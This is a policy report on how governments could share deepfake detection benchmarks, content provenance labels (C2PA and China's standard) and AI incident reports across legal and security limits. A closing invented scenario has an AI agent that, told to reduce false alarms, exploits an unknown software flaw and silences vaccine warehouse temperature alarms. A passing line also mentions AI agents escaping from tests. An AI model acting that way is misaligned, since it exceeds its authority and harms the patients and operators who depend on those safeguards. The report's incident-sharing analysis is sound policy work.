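Benchmark sets let governments compare deepfake detectors without sharing the detectors themselves. The UK Home Office and its partners are building an evaluation framework that tests tools on fraud, impersonation and non-consensual sexual images. The government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* says the results will set standards for industry once the work is complete. If the UK shared the test files or detailed scores, a smaller country could avoid buying a tool that had failed the UK's tests.

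*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes a public benchmark from Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS that contains more than 50,000 AI-made files. It includes 250 images from each of 43 generators but only ten videos per generator, partly to keep it too small for training a detector. Microsoft lists the latest update as spring 2026.

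Its creators nevertheless advise buyers not to use it to judge commercial detectors, because they cannot stop a vendor from training on the files. A government choosing a detector would need a secret test set.

The network of AI safety institutes took up synthetic content at its launch in November 2024. NIST reported that governments and foundations had committed more than $11 million to research on the subject, and South Korea planned to spend $7.2 million over four years. The commitments were national, so each country could choose its own projects, but the members also agreed on a joint research agenda.

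States can easily share a detector as software, but it is hard to keep the detector useful. The three government-backed detectors that Lin and colleagues tested came from Semantic Forensics, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. They missed more than four in five of the fake political images. The programme has ended, and the detectors may no longer receive updates. A foreign ministry that had downloaded one and trusted it because it came from DARPA would have been badly misled.

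An online service avoids this problem because the operator can update one central copy. Northwestern University has offered journalists such a service since July 2024, and its users include Agence France-Presse and the BBC. A government could offer one to its partners, but they would have to send it their files, which may be evidence in a criminal case.

Analysts' findings contain more than a score. WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers around the world to forensic experts. The experts can judge a file likely manipulated, likely authentic or inconclusive. A result may be inconclusive because, for example, the file is heavily compressed or nobody on the team knows the language well enough. WITNESS has used these cases to develop guidance on what makes a detection tool useful in practice. Governments could borrow the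 method, especially the "inconclusive" option, because a duty officer who must choose between "real" and "fake" will sometimes guess.

Alerts about an ongoing disinformation campaign are the most urgent information states exchange. Since March 2019, contact points in EU member states and institutions have used the EU's Rapid Alert System to share information about disinformation, whether or not it involves AI. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2021 that the system had helped members share information but had not yet issued an alert. Members may have found it easier to exchange analysis than to agree that a campaign was serious enough for an alert.

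Police cooperation has produced more visible results. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated sexual images of children. Danish police led the operation, and forces from 19 countries took part. The police already knew which platform had distributed the images, so they needed the suspects' identities more than a detector. In a fraud campaign, too, a foreign police force may find the criminals' phone numbers, bank accounts and web addresses more useful than proof that a voice is synthetic.

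### What forgers could learn

A forger who obtains a detector can alter a fake until the detector no longer flags it, and each additional government with a copy makes a leak more likely. Because of this danger, Chandra and colleagues gave access to their collection only to people who could show that they worked on detection or at a research institution.

However, keeping a detector secret protects it only partly, because a forger can practise on a free detector and have some success against the secret one. Miyachi and Uys ran their detector on images that other researchers had altered to fool seven different detectors. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught 71 percent of the unaltered fakes but only 11 percent of the most heavily altered ones.

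Governments can reduce the danger by sharing a detection service instead of the software, limiting how many files each partner can submit, and returning only a verdict. With an exact score, a forger could check whether each change to a fake had helped. But partners need the score to judge how much to trust an alarm, so a government could give it to a few named analysts.

Samples of fakes already in circulation are safer to share than detectors, because the forger and anyone who saw the fakes online already have the samples. A state that shares them mostly reveals which fakes it has noticed.

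### When states disagree about content

Two governments can exchange evidence on whether AI made a video even if they disagree about whether it should be deleted, because the first question is technical. For example, a video of a president singing a love song to a rival may be satire in one country and a crime in another. But that disagreement also affects which files each government chooses to send. If a government mainly reports jokes by its critics, it is asking its partners to help with censorship.

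The simplest remedy is to begin with content that nearly every state forbids, such as financial fraud and sexual images of children. Most scenarios in the British challenge involved such content. Election security is more contentious because incumbent governments have an interest in what voters see.

Some states may also want to make deepfakes themselves. In October 2024 the news site The Intercept published an American special operations document that sought technology for creating convincing fake people online, with photographs, video and sound. A government with such a programme would be unlikely to give partners its own fakes as samples, and it could use their detectors to test whether its fakes would go undetected. This is a strong reason not to share detectors widely, but two rivals could still exchange samples of the cloned voices that criminals use against both their populations.

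A government can abuse the exchange by reporting genuine footage of its soldiers or police as a deepfake. People have already wrongly called authentic images fake, and the collection that Lin and colleagues used includes some of these. A partner that receives the original file can test it and look for other recordings of the same event. If the government shares only its conclusion, the partner should not repeat it in public.

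## Content provenance and the recognition of foreign labels

A signed provenance record lets people check a file's origin instead of inferring it from the content, as detectors do. The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded in 2021. China requires a different format, which makes its labels hard to use abroad.

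### One photograph, from camera to viewer

Suppose Inês Duarte, an invented Portuguese photographer, takes a picture of a flooded market in Porto with a camera that supports C2PA. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the camera then makes a record in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the photograph, including details of the camera and a small preview image.
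2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a document called a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. It saves the whole record, called a manifest, inside the image file.

The secret key has a matching public key, which is included with the file in a certificate. Anyone can use it to check the signature, but not to produce a new one. The camera can sign without an internet connection.

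When an editor in Lisbon opens the file, a checking tool recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key to check the signature, then looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list. C2PA's own list names the authorities that may issue certificates, and C2PA says they may issue them only for products that its conformance programme has approved. This list replaced an interim one that C2PA froze on 1 January 2026.

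Certificates expire, so the record can also include a signed time stamp from an independent service. Ten years later, a tool can still confirm that the camera signed the picture while its certificate was valid.

### Honest edits, secret edits and lost records

The editor crops the picture with software that supports C2PA. The software adds a second record, which lists the crop, refers to the camera's record and contains a new hash and signature. A reader can then see both steps.

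If a forger paints a looter into the picture but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches and the tool rejects the record. Deleting the record would work better for the forger, because many genuine pictures have no record either.

| What happened to the picture | What the tool finds | What a viewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper cropped it | Two linked, valid records | The newspaper's software recorded a crop |
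| A forger altered it and left the record in place | The hash does not match | The file changed after the last signature |
| A forger altered it and signed it with an unlisted certificate | A valid signature from an unknown signer | Very little, unless the viewer trusts the signer |
| A platform removed the record | No record | Nothing about its origin |
| Somebody photographed an AI image on a screen with a C2PA camera | A valid record from a listed camera | A real camera photographed something |

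The last case shows the method's main limit. A valid record identifies the signer and shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but it does not show that the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents events. Duarte's flood picture would keep its valid record if somebody reposted it with a caption about a different city.

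A missing record is equally weak evidence that a file is fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record. The first consumer camera with C2PA, a Leica, went on sale only in October 2023, so pictures from older cameras never had a record.

### Recovering a lost record

A watermark or a stored fingerprint can link a picture to its record after a platform has removed the record from the file. The watermark encodes a number in tiny changes to the pixels, and software reads that number and uses it to fetch a copy of the record from an online database.

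Software computes a fingerprint, which is a short description of how a picture looks, and searches a database for similar fingerprints. This adds nothing to the picture. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when a platform compresses the file.

Suppose the fingerprint of Duarte's picture has 64 bits (ones and zeros) and compression changes four of them. A search that allows up to ten differences will find her record. If the bits of unrelated pictures matched only by chance, two such pictures would typically differ in about 32 bits, and would differ in ten or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. A search of a billion stored pictures would still return about ten wrong matches, so a person has to check the results.

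The search would probably find Duarte's record for the forged version too, because one added looter hardly changes the fingerprint. This is useful if the tool shows the original preview beside the forgery, but dangerous if it only reports that it has found a valid record.

Watermarks seem to survive ordinary uploads better than metadata, the descriptive data stored in a file. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and, for the videos only, YouTube. They then downloaded the copies where the platforms allowed it. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read, including Google's SynthID watermark, survived. Only four of the files contained SynthID, and nobody was trying to remove it, so the test provides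 little evidence of how well it would withstand a determined forger.

Watermarks are harder for a foreign government to use, because reading them usually requires the AI company's own detection tool. In August 2026, the news site Indicator and WITNESS looked for such tools at 13 AI companies. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

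### The labelling laws

China has the most detailed rules. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

Providers must add a visible or audible label where AI content could mislead the public. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, an image needs text at its edge or corner that mentions AI and either generation or synthesis. The characters must be at least 5 percent as tall as the image's shorter side, which is 54 pixels for a 1,080 by 1,920 image. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken label or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

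Providers must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata. Watermarks are optional. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own duty to label it and then keep the logs for at least six months.

The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025, English copy from AGORA) require Chinese platforms to look for these labels. A platform that finds a hidden label must tell viewers that AI made the content. If it finds no label but the uploader says the content is AI-made, it must warn viewers that this may be so. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI-made content. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels.

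The European Union sets goals and leaves the format more open. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that machines can recognise it. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, though private individuals acting for personal purposes are exempt. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable mark.

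A voluntary code of practice, final since 10 June, explains how to comply with the transparency rules. Its second draft encouraged providers to record the AI system, its provider, the time and, for altered media, the type of change, according to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026). Indicator counted 82 signatories to the section for AI providers, who also commit to building a detector. In *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that break the transparency rules risk the same maximum fines that OpenAI and Anthropic face in the AI Office's investigation.

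California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day as Article 50. It covers generative AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free tool for checking whether the system made or altered a file (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, 2026). The Act also requires a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. A later law will require large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available" to users.

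India's amended Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or an identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers and label any that is synthetic.

| | China | European Union | California | India |
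|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Fixed metadata fields | Machine-readable mark, format open | Provider, system, time and identifier | Metadata or identifier, where feasible |
| Visible label | On content that could mislead | On deepfakes | Provider must offer one as an option | On synthetic media |
| Duty of platforms | Check metadata and label | Labelling expected of the largest platforms, not strictly required | Show provenance information, under the later law | Large platforms check declarations and label |

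Simmons & Simmons see the European and Californian rules as the start of a de facto global standard. A company could probably satisfy both with a C2PA record and a watermark, but the same record would not meet China's standard, which specifies the exact fields a record must contain.

### Translating a Chinese label

Suppose a Hangzhou company's image generator makes a picture of a burning bridge, and someone posts it on a Chinese platform. A German newspaper receives a copy and wants to keep the image's provenance information in a C2PA record.

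| Chinese field | Sample entry | Closest match in C2PA | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 (AI-made) | The source type for AI-made media | Nothing for 1; values 2 (possibly) and 3 (suspected) have no standard match |
| ContentProducer | Heron Lake | The signer's certificate | Proof, because anyone can type a name into the field |
| ProduceID | HL-0417 | A number in an added statement | Its use abroad, since only Heron Lake can look it up |
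| ReservedCode1 | Empty | The hash and signature | Proof that nobody changed the label |
| ContentPropagator | Plum Street | A second record, signed by the platform | Proof that Plum Street added it |
| PropagateID | PS-88213 | A number in an added statement | Its use abroad, since only Plum Street can look it up |
| ReservedCode2 | Empty | The platform's hash and signature | Proof that nobody changed the platform's entry |

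The field that marks a picture as AI-made is the easiest to translate, because C2PA has adopted a widely used term from IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Identification numbers are harder to translate, because IPTC says no global system exists for numbering individual pieces of content.

The most important loss is proof that the label has not been altered. Providers may use the reserved fields to protect the label's integrity, but they don't have to, and each can choose its own method. The standard's example is a 40-character string, the length of a common type of hash. If a provider used a plain hash without a secret key, a forger could change the label and compute a new hash to match.

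The German newspaper can't repair this afterwards. It can honestly sign a statement that the file arrived with a label naming Heron Lake, which is useful, but not one that Heron Lake made the picture.

Translation in the other direction loses even more. The Chinese label has no value for a genuine photograph, so Duarte's picture would have no label. It also has no field for the time or for a list of edits, and the standard allows only one copy of the hidden label in a file, so the labels cannot hold a history.

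A file can carry both formats if the software adds them in the right order. Heron Lake would have to write the Chinese label first and sign the C2PA record afterwards. But Chinese law requires Plum Street to add its own name and number to the metadata when it publishes the picture. If the C2PA hash covers that part of the file, it will no longer match, and a European tool will report that somebody changed the file. Plum Street could avoid this by signing a new C2PA record, but Chinese law does not require it to.

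Western platforms already receive files with Chinese labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 17 files, of which three, made with the Chinese tools Kling and HappyHorse, contained the Chinese metadata field. C2PA's checking tool returned an error for all three. The platforms labelled 4 of the 11 uploads of these files, compared with 28 of 38 uploads of files with a C2PA record. They also labelled 2 of 7 uploads from a tool that added only a visible watermark, so the Chinese field may have made little difference. These numbers are small, but they provide no evidence that the platforms routinely read the Chinese label.

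### How often platforms show labels

Even a perfect translation would be useless if platforms did not show the result. Four audits have measured how often platforms label AI-made posts.

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* tested eight platforms with one video from OpenAI's Sora app. All eight removed the video's C2PA record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Indicator reported a larger test on five platforms the same month and repeated it in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos.

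| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 platform labelled it |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 labelled (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on 5 platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on 4 platforms | 36 labelled (61%) |

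The rates have risen, although the audits used different AI tools and platforms. In the September test, Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. Some of these labels appeared only in the post's description.

Platforms did worse on posts from real users. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts, most of them from searches for terms such as "war", "flood" and "police". Platforms had labelled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the researchers found on these risky subjects, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Many of their makers presumably used tools that add no marks, or removed the marks before posting. A test with fresh files from well-known AI tools does not cover these cases.

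Platforms can also mislabel genuine content as AI-made. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such mistakes. If a platform repeats a wrong label from a platform in another country, the creator may have to appeal in a foreign language to a company they have never dealt with.

### What mutual recognition would require

Reading a foreign label requires no treaty. China has published its format, including a guide to where the fields go in each type of image file (Digital Policy Alert, *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, 2025), so European platforms could start reading it without asking China's permission. To rely on the label, a government would also need some assurance that the named company wrote it.

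The governments would first need a short list of facts that every label contains. Four would probably be enough: whether AI made or altered the file, the provider, the time and a reference number. China would have to add the time to its labels, and the other governments would have to agree on a fixed place for each fact, which European law does not yet prescribe.

States would also have to accept each other's signers. C2PA's trust list is the obvious starting point, but C2PA is an industry coalition, and American companies make up much of its steering committee. Some governments may not want it to decide which of their companies count as trusted signers. TikTok joined the committee in July 2026, which gives a company with Chinese roots some say, though not the Chinese government.

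Separate lists are the main alternative. In a draft on how to design them, Christian Paquin lets the checking tool, the platform or the user decide which lists to trust. A Portuguese tool could load both C2PA's list and a Chinese one, and tell the user which list each signer is on. The latest version of the C2PA standard already lets software record which trust list it used to check an earlier record. But China would have to require signatures, perhaps in the reserved fields, before a Chinese list could work.

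Governments would need a quick way to withdraw trust from a signing key. Suppose thieves steal Heron Lake's key on 3 March, and the company discovers the theft on 10 March. For those seven days, every checking tool accepts the thieves' forgeries. The authority that issued the certificate then revokes it, backdating the revocation to 3 March. Tools can still accept pictures with an independent time stamp from before that date, because the thieves cannot obtain a time stamp for the past. If Germany's tools update their revocation list only once a month, they will accept the forgeries for weeks longer, so the contact points would have to pass on revocations as urgently as other warnings.

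The hardest case is a state that deliberately has false records signed. It could order a camera maker to sign a fake video of a border attack, or order a platform to label genuine footage of police violence as "suspected" AI content. Foreign platforms that copied the label automatically would spread the false claim.

A recognition agreement could limit the damage by requiring platforms to attribute each foreign label. Viewers can weigh a claim such as "Plum Street suspects that AI made this video", whereas a plain "AI-made" label looks like the platform's own finding. Governments could also recognise only the labels that providers put on their own output, since a provider usually has little to gain from falsely claiming that its generator made something.

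A foreign signature on a supposedly genuine recording should count for less, especially if the signer's government is a party to the dispute. If a signing company is caught lying, other states can remove it from their lists and keep the country's other signers. Removing them all would also discard thousands of honest labels on advertisements and holiday pictures.

States can recognise each other's labels without contributing equally. India may import far more labelled media than it exports, but its users still benefit when a foreign label works on their phones. The arrangement is therefore closer to diffuse reciprocity than to a trade. The network of AI safety institutes planned to discuss shared principles on synthetic content, according to NIST, but it does not include China, whose label format differs most from the others.

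### Protecting journalists and dissidents

A record of a file's origin can endanger the person who made the file. Suppose a nurse films soldiers beating a patient and sends the video to a foreign newspaper. If the record includes her name or the ward's location, the soldiers can find her. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, notes that C2PA's own study of possible harms lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech as risks.

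The C2PA design answers part of this objection, because the signer need not be the author. The maker of the nurse's camera app can sign the record without knowing who she is. Anyone who wants credit can add a separate signed statement of identity, which the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* treats as independent of the tool's signature. When the newspaper edits the video, it can also remove sensitive details such as the location from the earlier record. The specification requires the new record to declare the removal, and it forbids removing the list of edits or the hash.

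This protection depends on how companies build their products. An app could include the phone owner's name by default, and the World Privacy Forum warns that products may override C2PA's privacy guidance. Even without a name, a certificate unique to one phone would let an investigator link the nurse's video to her holiday pictures. Manufacturers can prevent this by using a new certificate for each file or the same one for many phones.

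The Chinese label does not include the user's name, but its reference number could lead the authorities to the provider's records, and from there to the account that made a satirical picture. Other governments that recognise the label should therefore ask China why it wants such numbers before sending them.

The nurse could remove the whole record before sending the video, but viewers may then trust it less. The full World Privacy Forum report notes that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. Governments could reduce this pressure by agreeing that platforms will not hide or demote a video merely because its record is missing or does not name the author.

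## Legal and security limits on what a government may pass on

An official who holds a report of an AI incident often cannot simply forward it to a colleague abroad. The company wrote it for one authority, under rules that protect its business, and it may also contain patients' names or describe an unrepaired flaw. Most of these rules still allow a short warning, but they mainly restrict the details another government would need to understand the failure.

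### Confidential reports and trade secrets

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and national security. They may ask companies only for data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article has applied since August 2025, under the timetable in Article 113.

Confidential information can leave the EU if the exchange is necessary and complies with the relevant international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a regulatory authority in a country that has a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". Under such an arrangement, the AI Office could send an Australian regulator what OpenAI told it about the Hugging Face attack. It is less clear whether the Office could send the same file to CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, because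 they test models but are not regulators.

Warnings are easier to pass on because Article 78 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties on "the dissemination of warnings, including in the context of cross-border cooperation". This does not oblige the AI Office to warn a government outside the EU. But an official who wanted to tell the Australian government that AI agents had been escaping from tests could argue that the article did not forbid it, especially if the message contained no trade secrets.

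California's SB 53 has no equivalent provision for foreign authorities. According to the text that CounselStack reproduces, the state may send incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. A British official's best route to a Californian report is therefore through the federal government, and SB 53 does not specify what federal officials may do with it. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must produce an anonymized annual summary from January 2027, but it will come too late to serve as a warning.

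A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as the way a developer trained its model. A warning seldom needs to include trade secrets, though an explanation of the cause might. Companies can label too much as secret, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade secrecy claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act. If a regulator asked companies to mark any trade secrets when filing a report, it could forward the rest the same day.

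### Classified and personal information

A government that receives classified information from an ally normally needs the ally's permission to pass it on, because the ally knows better which details would expose an agent or an intercepted phone line. This can delay warnings. If Britain tells Canada about stolen model weights and Canada then learns that the thieves are operating in Kenya, Canada has to ask Britain before it can warn Kenya. Intelligence services often avoid this delay by adding a short unclassified version that the recipient may share freely.

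The AI Act contains a weaker rule of this kind. Authorities must consult the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but do not need its consent. The rule covers only certain systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, and only disclosures that would endanger public and national security.

Classification can also keep a warning from reaching those who need it within the same country. Gekker and colleagues call for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI laboratories, which would need staff cleared to read it.

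The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force (text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory). That law allows transfers of personal data outside the EU only when the European Commission has found the receiving country's protection adequate, when agreed safeguards apply, or in some exceptional cases, such as to save a life. An authority can usually avoid these restrictions by leaving out names, but chat transcripts need more care because they can identify a patient even without a name.

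### Export controls

Export controls can cover technical information as well as goods, so emailing a controlled design abroad may require a licence. A one-page warning is unlikely to contain controlled information, but the controls could apply to model weights or to a test that draws out knowledge of weapons.

Trade restrictions can also unintentionally reduce reporting. The United States keeps an "entity list" of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites an earlier study by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which found that firms reported significantly fewer software vulnerabilities after they were listed. American companies thus lost warnings about flaws in their own products.

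### China's limits

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, defines a state secret as a matter of national security and interests that officials have designated by legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time. This definition follows a translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. It is broad enough to cover a failure at a power company, but an incident becomes a state secret only once officials designate it.

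The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts what Chinese companies and individuals may send abroad. Article 36 bars them from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" (DigiChina translation, 2021) without official approval. In serious cases a company risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan and an order to suspend business. According to the Chinese law firm GLO (2021), the ban also covers data that a company volunteers, and can apply even to filings with the American financial regulator.

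A Chinese developer could therefore not answer a subpoena from California's attorney general without Beijing's approval. The EU AI Office, which can impose fines, might also count as law enforcement, while a testing institute might not. But Article 36 lets the Chinese authorities themselves answer foreign requests under treaties or "the principle of equality and reciprocity", so an official channel is the safest legal route for a Chinese company's data. The reference to reciprocity could lead officials to expect an equal return for each item, although it could also mean only that both governments answer requests on similar terms.

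A third rule, also from 2021, covers software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises it article by article. Companies must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may give the details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers" (the makers of the product).

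*China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (Schneier, 2021) points out that, under the exception for makers, a Chinese researcher may still tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a security flaw in an American AI agent could therefore report it to the developer, but not to CAISI. It is less clear whether the rule covers a weakness in a model's behaviour, as opposed to its software. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists the rule among China's cybersecurity requirements.

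### What followed the vulnerability rule

The Chinese authorities appear to have enforced the rule within months. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software program. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) notes that the legal basis for the suspension is unclear.

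Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. Another partner is a Chinese military contractor linked to a hack of an American health insurer. Chinese intelligence officers therefore have a way to learn of flaws that companies have not yet fixed.

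It is harder to show that the rule led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. But Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. There was also evidence by 2017 that the Ministry of State Security was keeping serious flaws out of a public database so that it could use them in attacks, so the practice is older than the rule.

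Later figures do not show a steady rise. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* counts 12 zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2023, five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025. The company, which sells security intelligence, thinks China may be saving its best flaws for a crisis, and notes that Chinese institutions now disclose fewer flaws publicly. It also concedes that outsiders may not see every attack. The counts cannot settle the question, because stockpiling could explain a fall in attacks and greater supply could explain a rise.

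Much of this research comes from American institutions and security companies, which examine China more closely than their own government. The United States also keeps some flaws secret. Its agencies use a formal procedure to decide whether to disclose a flaw, and Recorded Future says the procedure generally favours disclosure. Intelligence agencies in general spend millions of dollars buying undisclosed flaws and thousands of hours looking for them, according to Temple-Raston (2024). In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until hackers stole its tools. The main difference is that Chinese companies and researchers must report flaws to their government, while American ones can generally choose whether to do so.

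### Attack, enforcement and competition

American officials have good reason to fear that Chinese hackers would exploit a reported flaw. If a warning describes an unrepaired flaw in hospital software and a Chinese company recognises it, the company must report the flaw to the ministry within two days. American officials should therefore assume that anything they tell a Chinese operator about a flaw may reach the Ministry of State Security before a repair is ready.

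Chinese officials could fear the same, given what American agencies keep, but they also have to consider how American officials might use a report against Chinese developers. A full report on a failed Chinese model might reveal which chips the developer used to train it, and American officials could use that to look for breaches of their export controls. Even a report without technical details could provide an argument for banning the product.

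Companies worry more about competitors. An account of why a model failed may reveal how it was trained and which methods the developer has abandoned, saving a rival months of work. The same worry arises between allies, since a French developer may trust the American government not to attack it but still not want its report to reach an American competitor.

### Ways to narrow the problem

The most reliable protection is to leave out what the recipient does not need, as the warning about the Sichuan waterworks did. Unlike a promise, this works even if the recipient is dishonest or thieves break into its computers. However, the recipient may then be unable to search for the same fault elsewhere, as in the Wrenmail case.

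A use restriction lets the sender provide more detail while limiting what the recipient does with it. The EU adopted a domestic restriction in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Information that the AI Office collects under its new powers over AI systems may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The limit protects a company whose file might interest the tax authorities. It could also make an official hesitate to send the file to a foreign health regulator, although protecting health is one of the Act's aims.

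A restriction on shared information gives little protection if the recipient's own law requires the recipient to break it. Microsoft faced this problem in a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its products. The programme's contract forbids partners to take part in attacks (Satter, *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*). In 2025 hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to breach more than 400 government agencies and companies, and Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored groups. Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked the details, but the cause was still unclear that August (Claims Journal, *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, 2025).

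Microsoft limited what it shares with some partners without waiting for proof. Its Chinese partners used to receive information at least 24 hours before a patch came out. Microsoft now gives partners in any country with mandatory disclosure general information six hours ahead, without the sample code that demonstrates an attack. Governments could likewise decide how much to share based on the recipient's legal duties as well as its promises.

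Markings tell each reader how far a document may travel. The Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme in cybersecurity, uses four main labels:

- TLP:RED: only the individual recipients
- TLP:AMBER: people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know
- TLP:GREEN: the recipient's wider professional community
- TLP:CLEAR: anyone

Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels show how widely a document may be shared. Intrinsec's *China* (2024), a security company's study of the Chinese vulnerability rule, is marked TLP:CLEAR, for example. The labels prevent honest mistakes, such as an official forwarding a sensitive report to a mailing list. They have no legal force of their own, so they do not override a duty to report a flaw or a court order to produce a document.

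Before sharing reports, two regulators can sign a memorandum that specifies who may read a report, when the recipient must delete it, and whether the recipient may use it to impose a fine. If the memorandum bars the recipient from using a report for enforcement, it should still let the recipient take a dangerous product off the market. The recipient could also promise to warn the sender if a court or another ministry demands the report. The EU needs an arrangement of this kind before it can send confidential information abroad.

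A neutral body could collect reports from many governments, remove the names and describe the patterns. But the AI Act allows confidential exchange only with foreign regulatory authorities, SB 53 does not list such a body, and China's vulnerability rule would not let Chinese companies send it details of flaws. At first, the body might have to work with reports from which governments had already removed sensitive details.

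The body would also need to protect its files. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told The Record that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a "treasure trove" for adversaries. The body could reduce the danger by accepting technical details only after a flaw has been repaired.

### One report in three versions

Suppose Corran Labs, an invented American developer, sells an AI agent that manages refrigerated warehouses. On 12 April 2027 a vaccine distributor asks the agent to reduce false alarms. The agent exploits an unknown flaw in ColdGate, the warehouses' control software, and silences the temperature alarms at sites in Denver and Qingdao. The Denver staff notice nine hours later and discard 9,000 doses. ColdGate's Danish maker needs until 22 April to repair the flaw.

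Corran's full report to CAISI contains the logs, the name of the employee who gave the instruction, and details of a recent change in training that may have caused the behaviour. An American intelligence agency adds a classified note that criminals may know about the flaw.

| | Britain, under a confidentiality agreement | China, through the alert channel | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date sent | 13 April | 12 April | 30 April |
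| Event | Agent silenced alarms in Denver and Qingdao | Agent silenced alarms in Qingdao, with exact times | Agent silenced alarms at two vaccine warehouses; 9,000 doses discarded in Denver |
| AI system | Corran's agent, with its version | An American company's agent, now stopped | Corran's agent, with its version |
| ColdGate flaw | Enough detail to detect an intrusion | Not mentioned | A repair is available |
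| Likely cause | A recent change in training, without the method | Not mentioned | Agent treated the alarms as a fault to remove |
| Request | Check British warehouses for the same intrusion | Check temperatures by hand and keep server records | Install the repair and limit agents' control over alarms |
| Conditions | TLP:AMBER; not for use in fining Corran | Use only to protect the warehouse and its patients | TLP:CLEAR |

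None of the versions includes the employee's name. The classified note goes to London separately, through intelligence channels, if the agency that wrote it agrees.

British officials can find out whether the agent has done the same thing in Britain, and whether other companies' agents also switch off alarms. Because the training method is a trade secret, they cannot check Corran's explanation of the cause and will have to ask Corran for the method if they need it.

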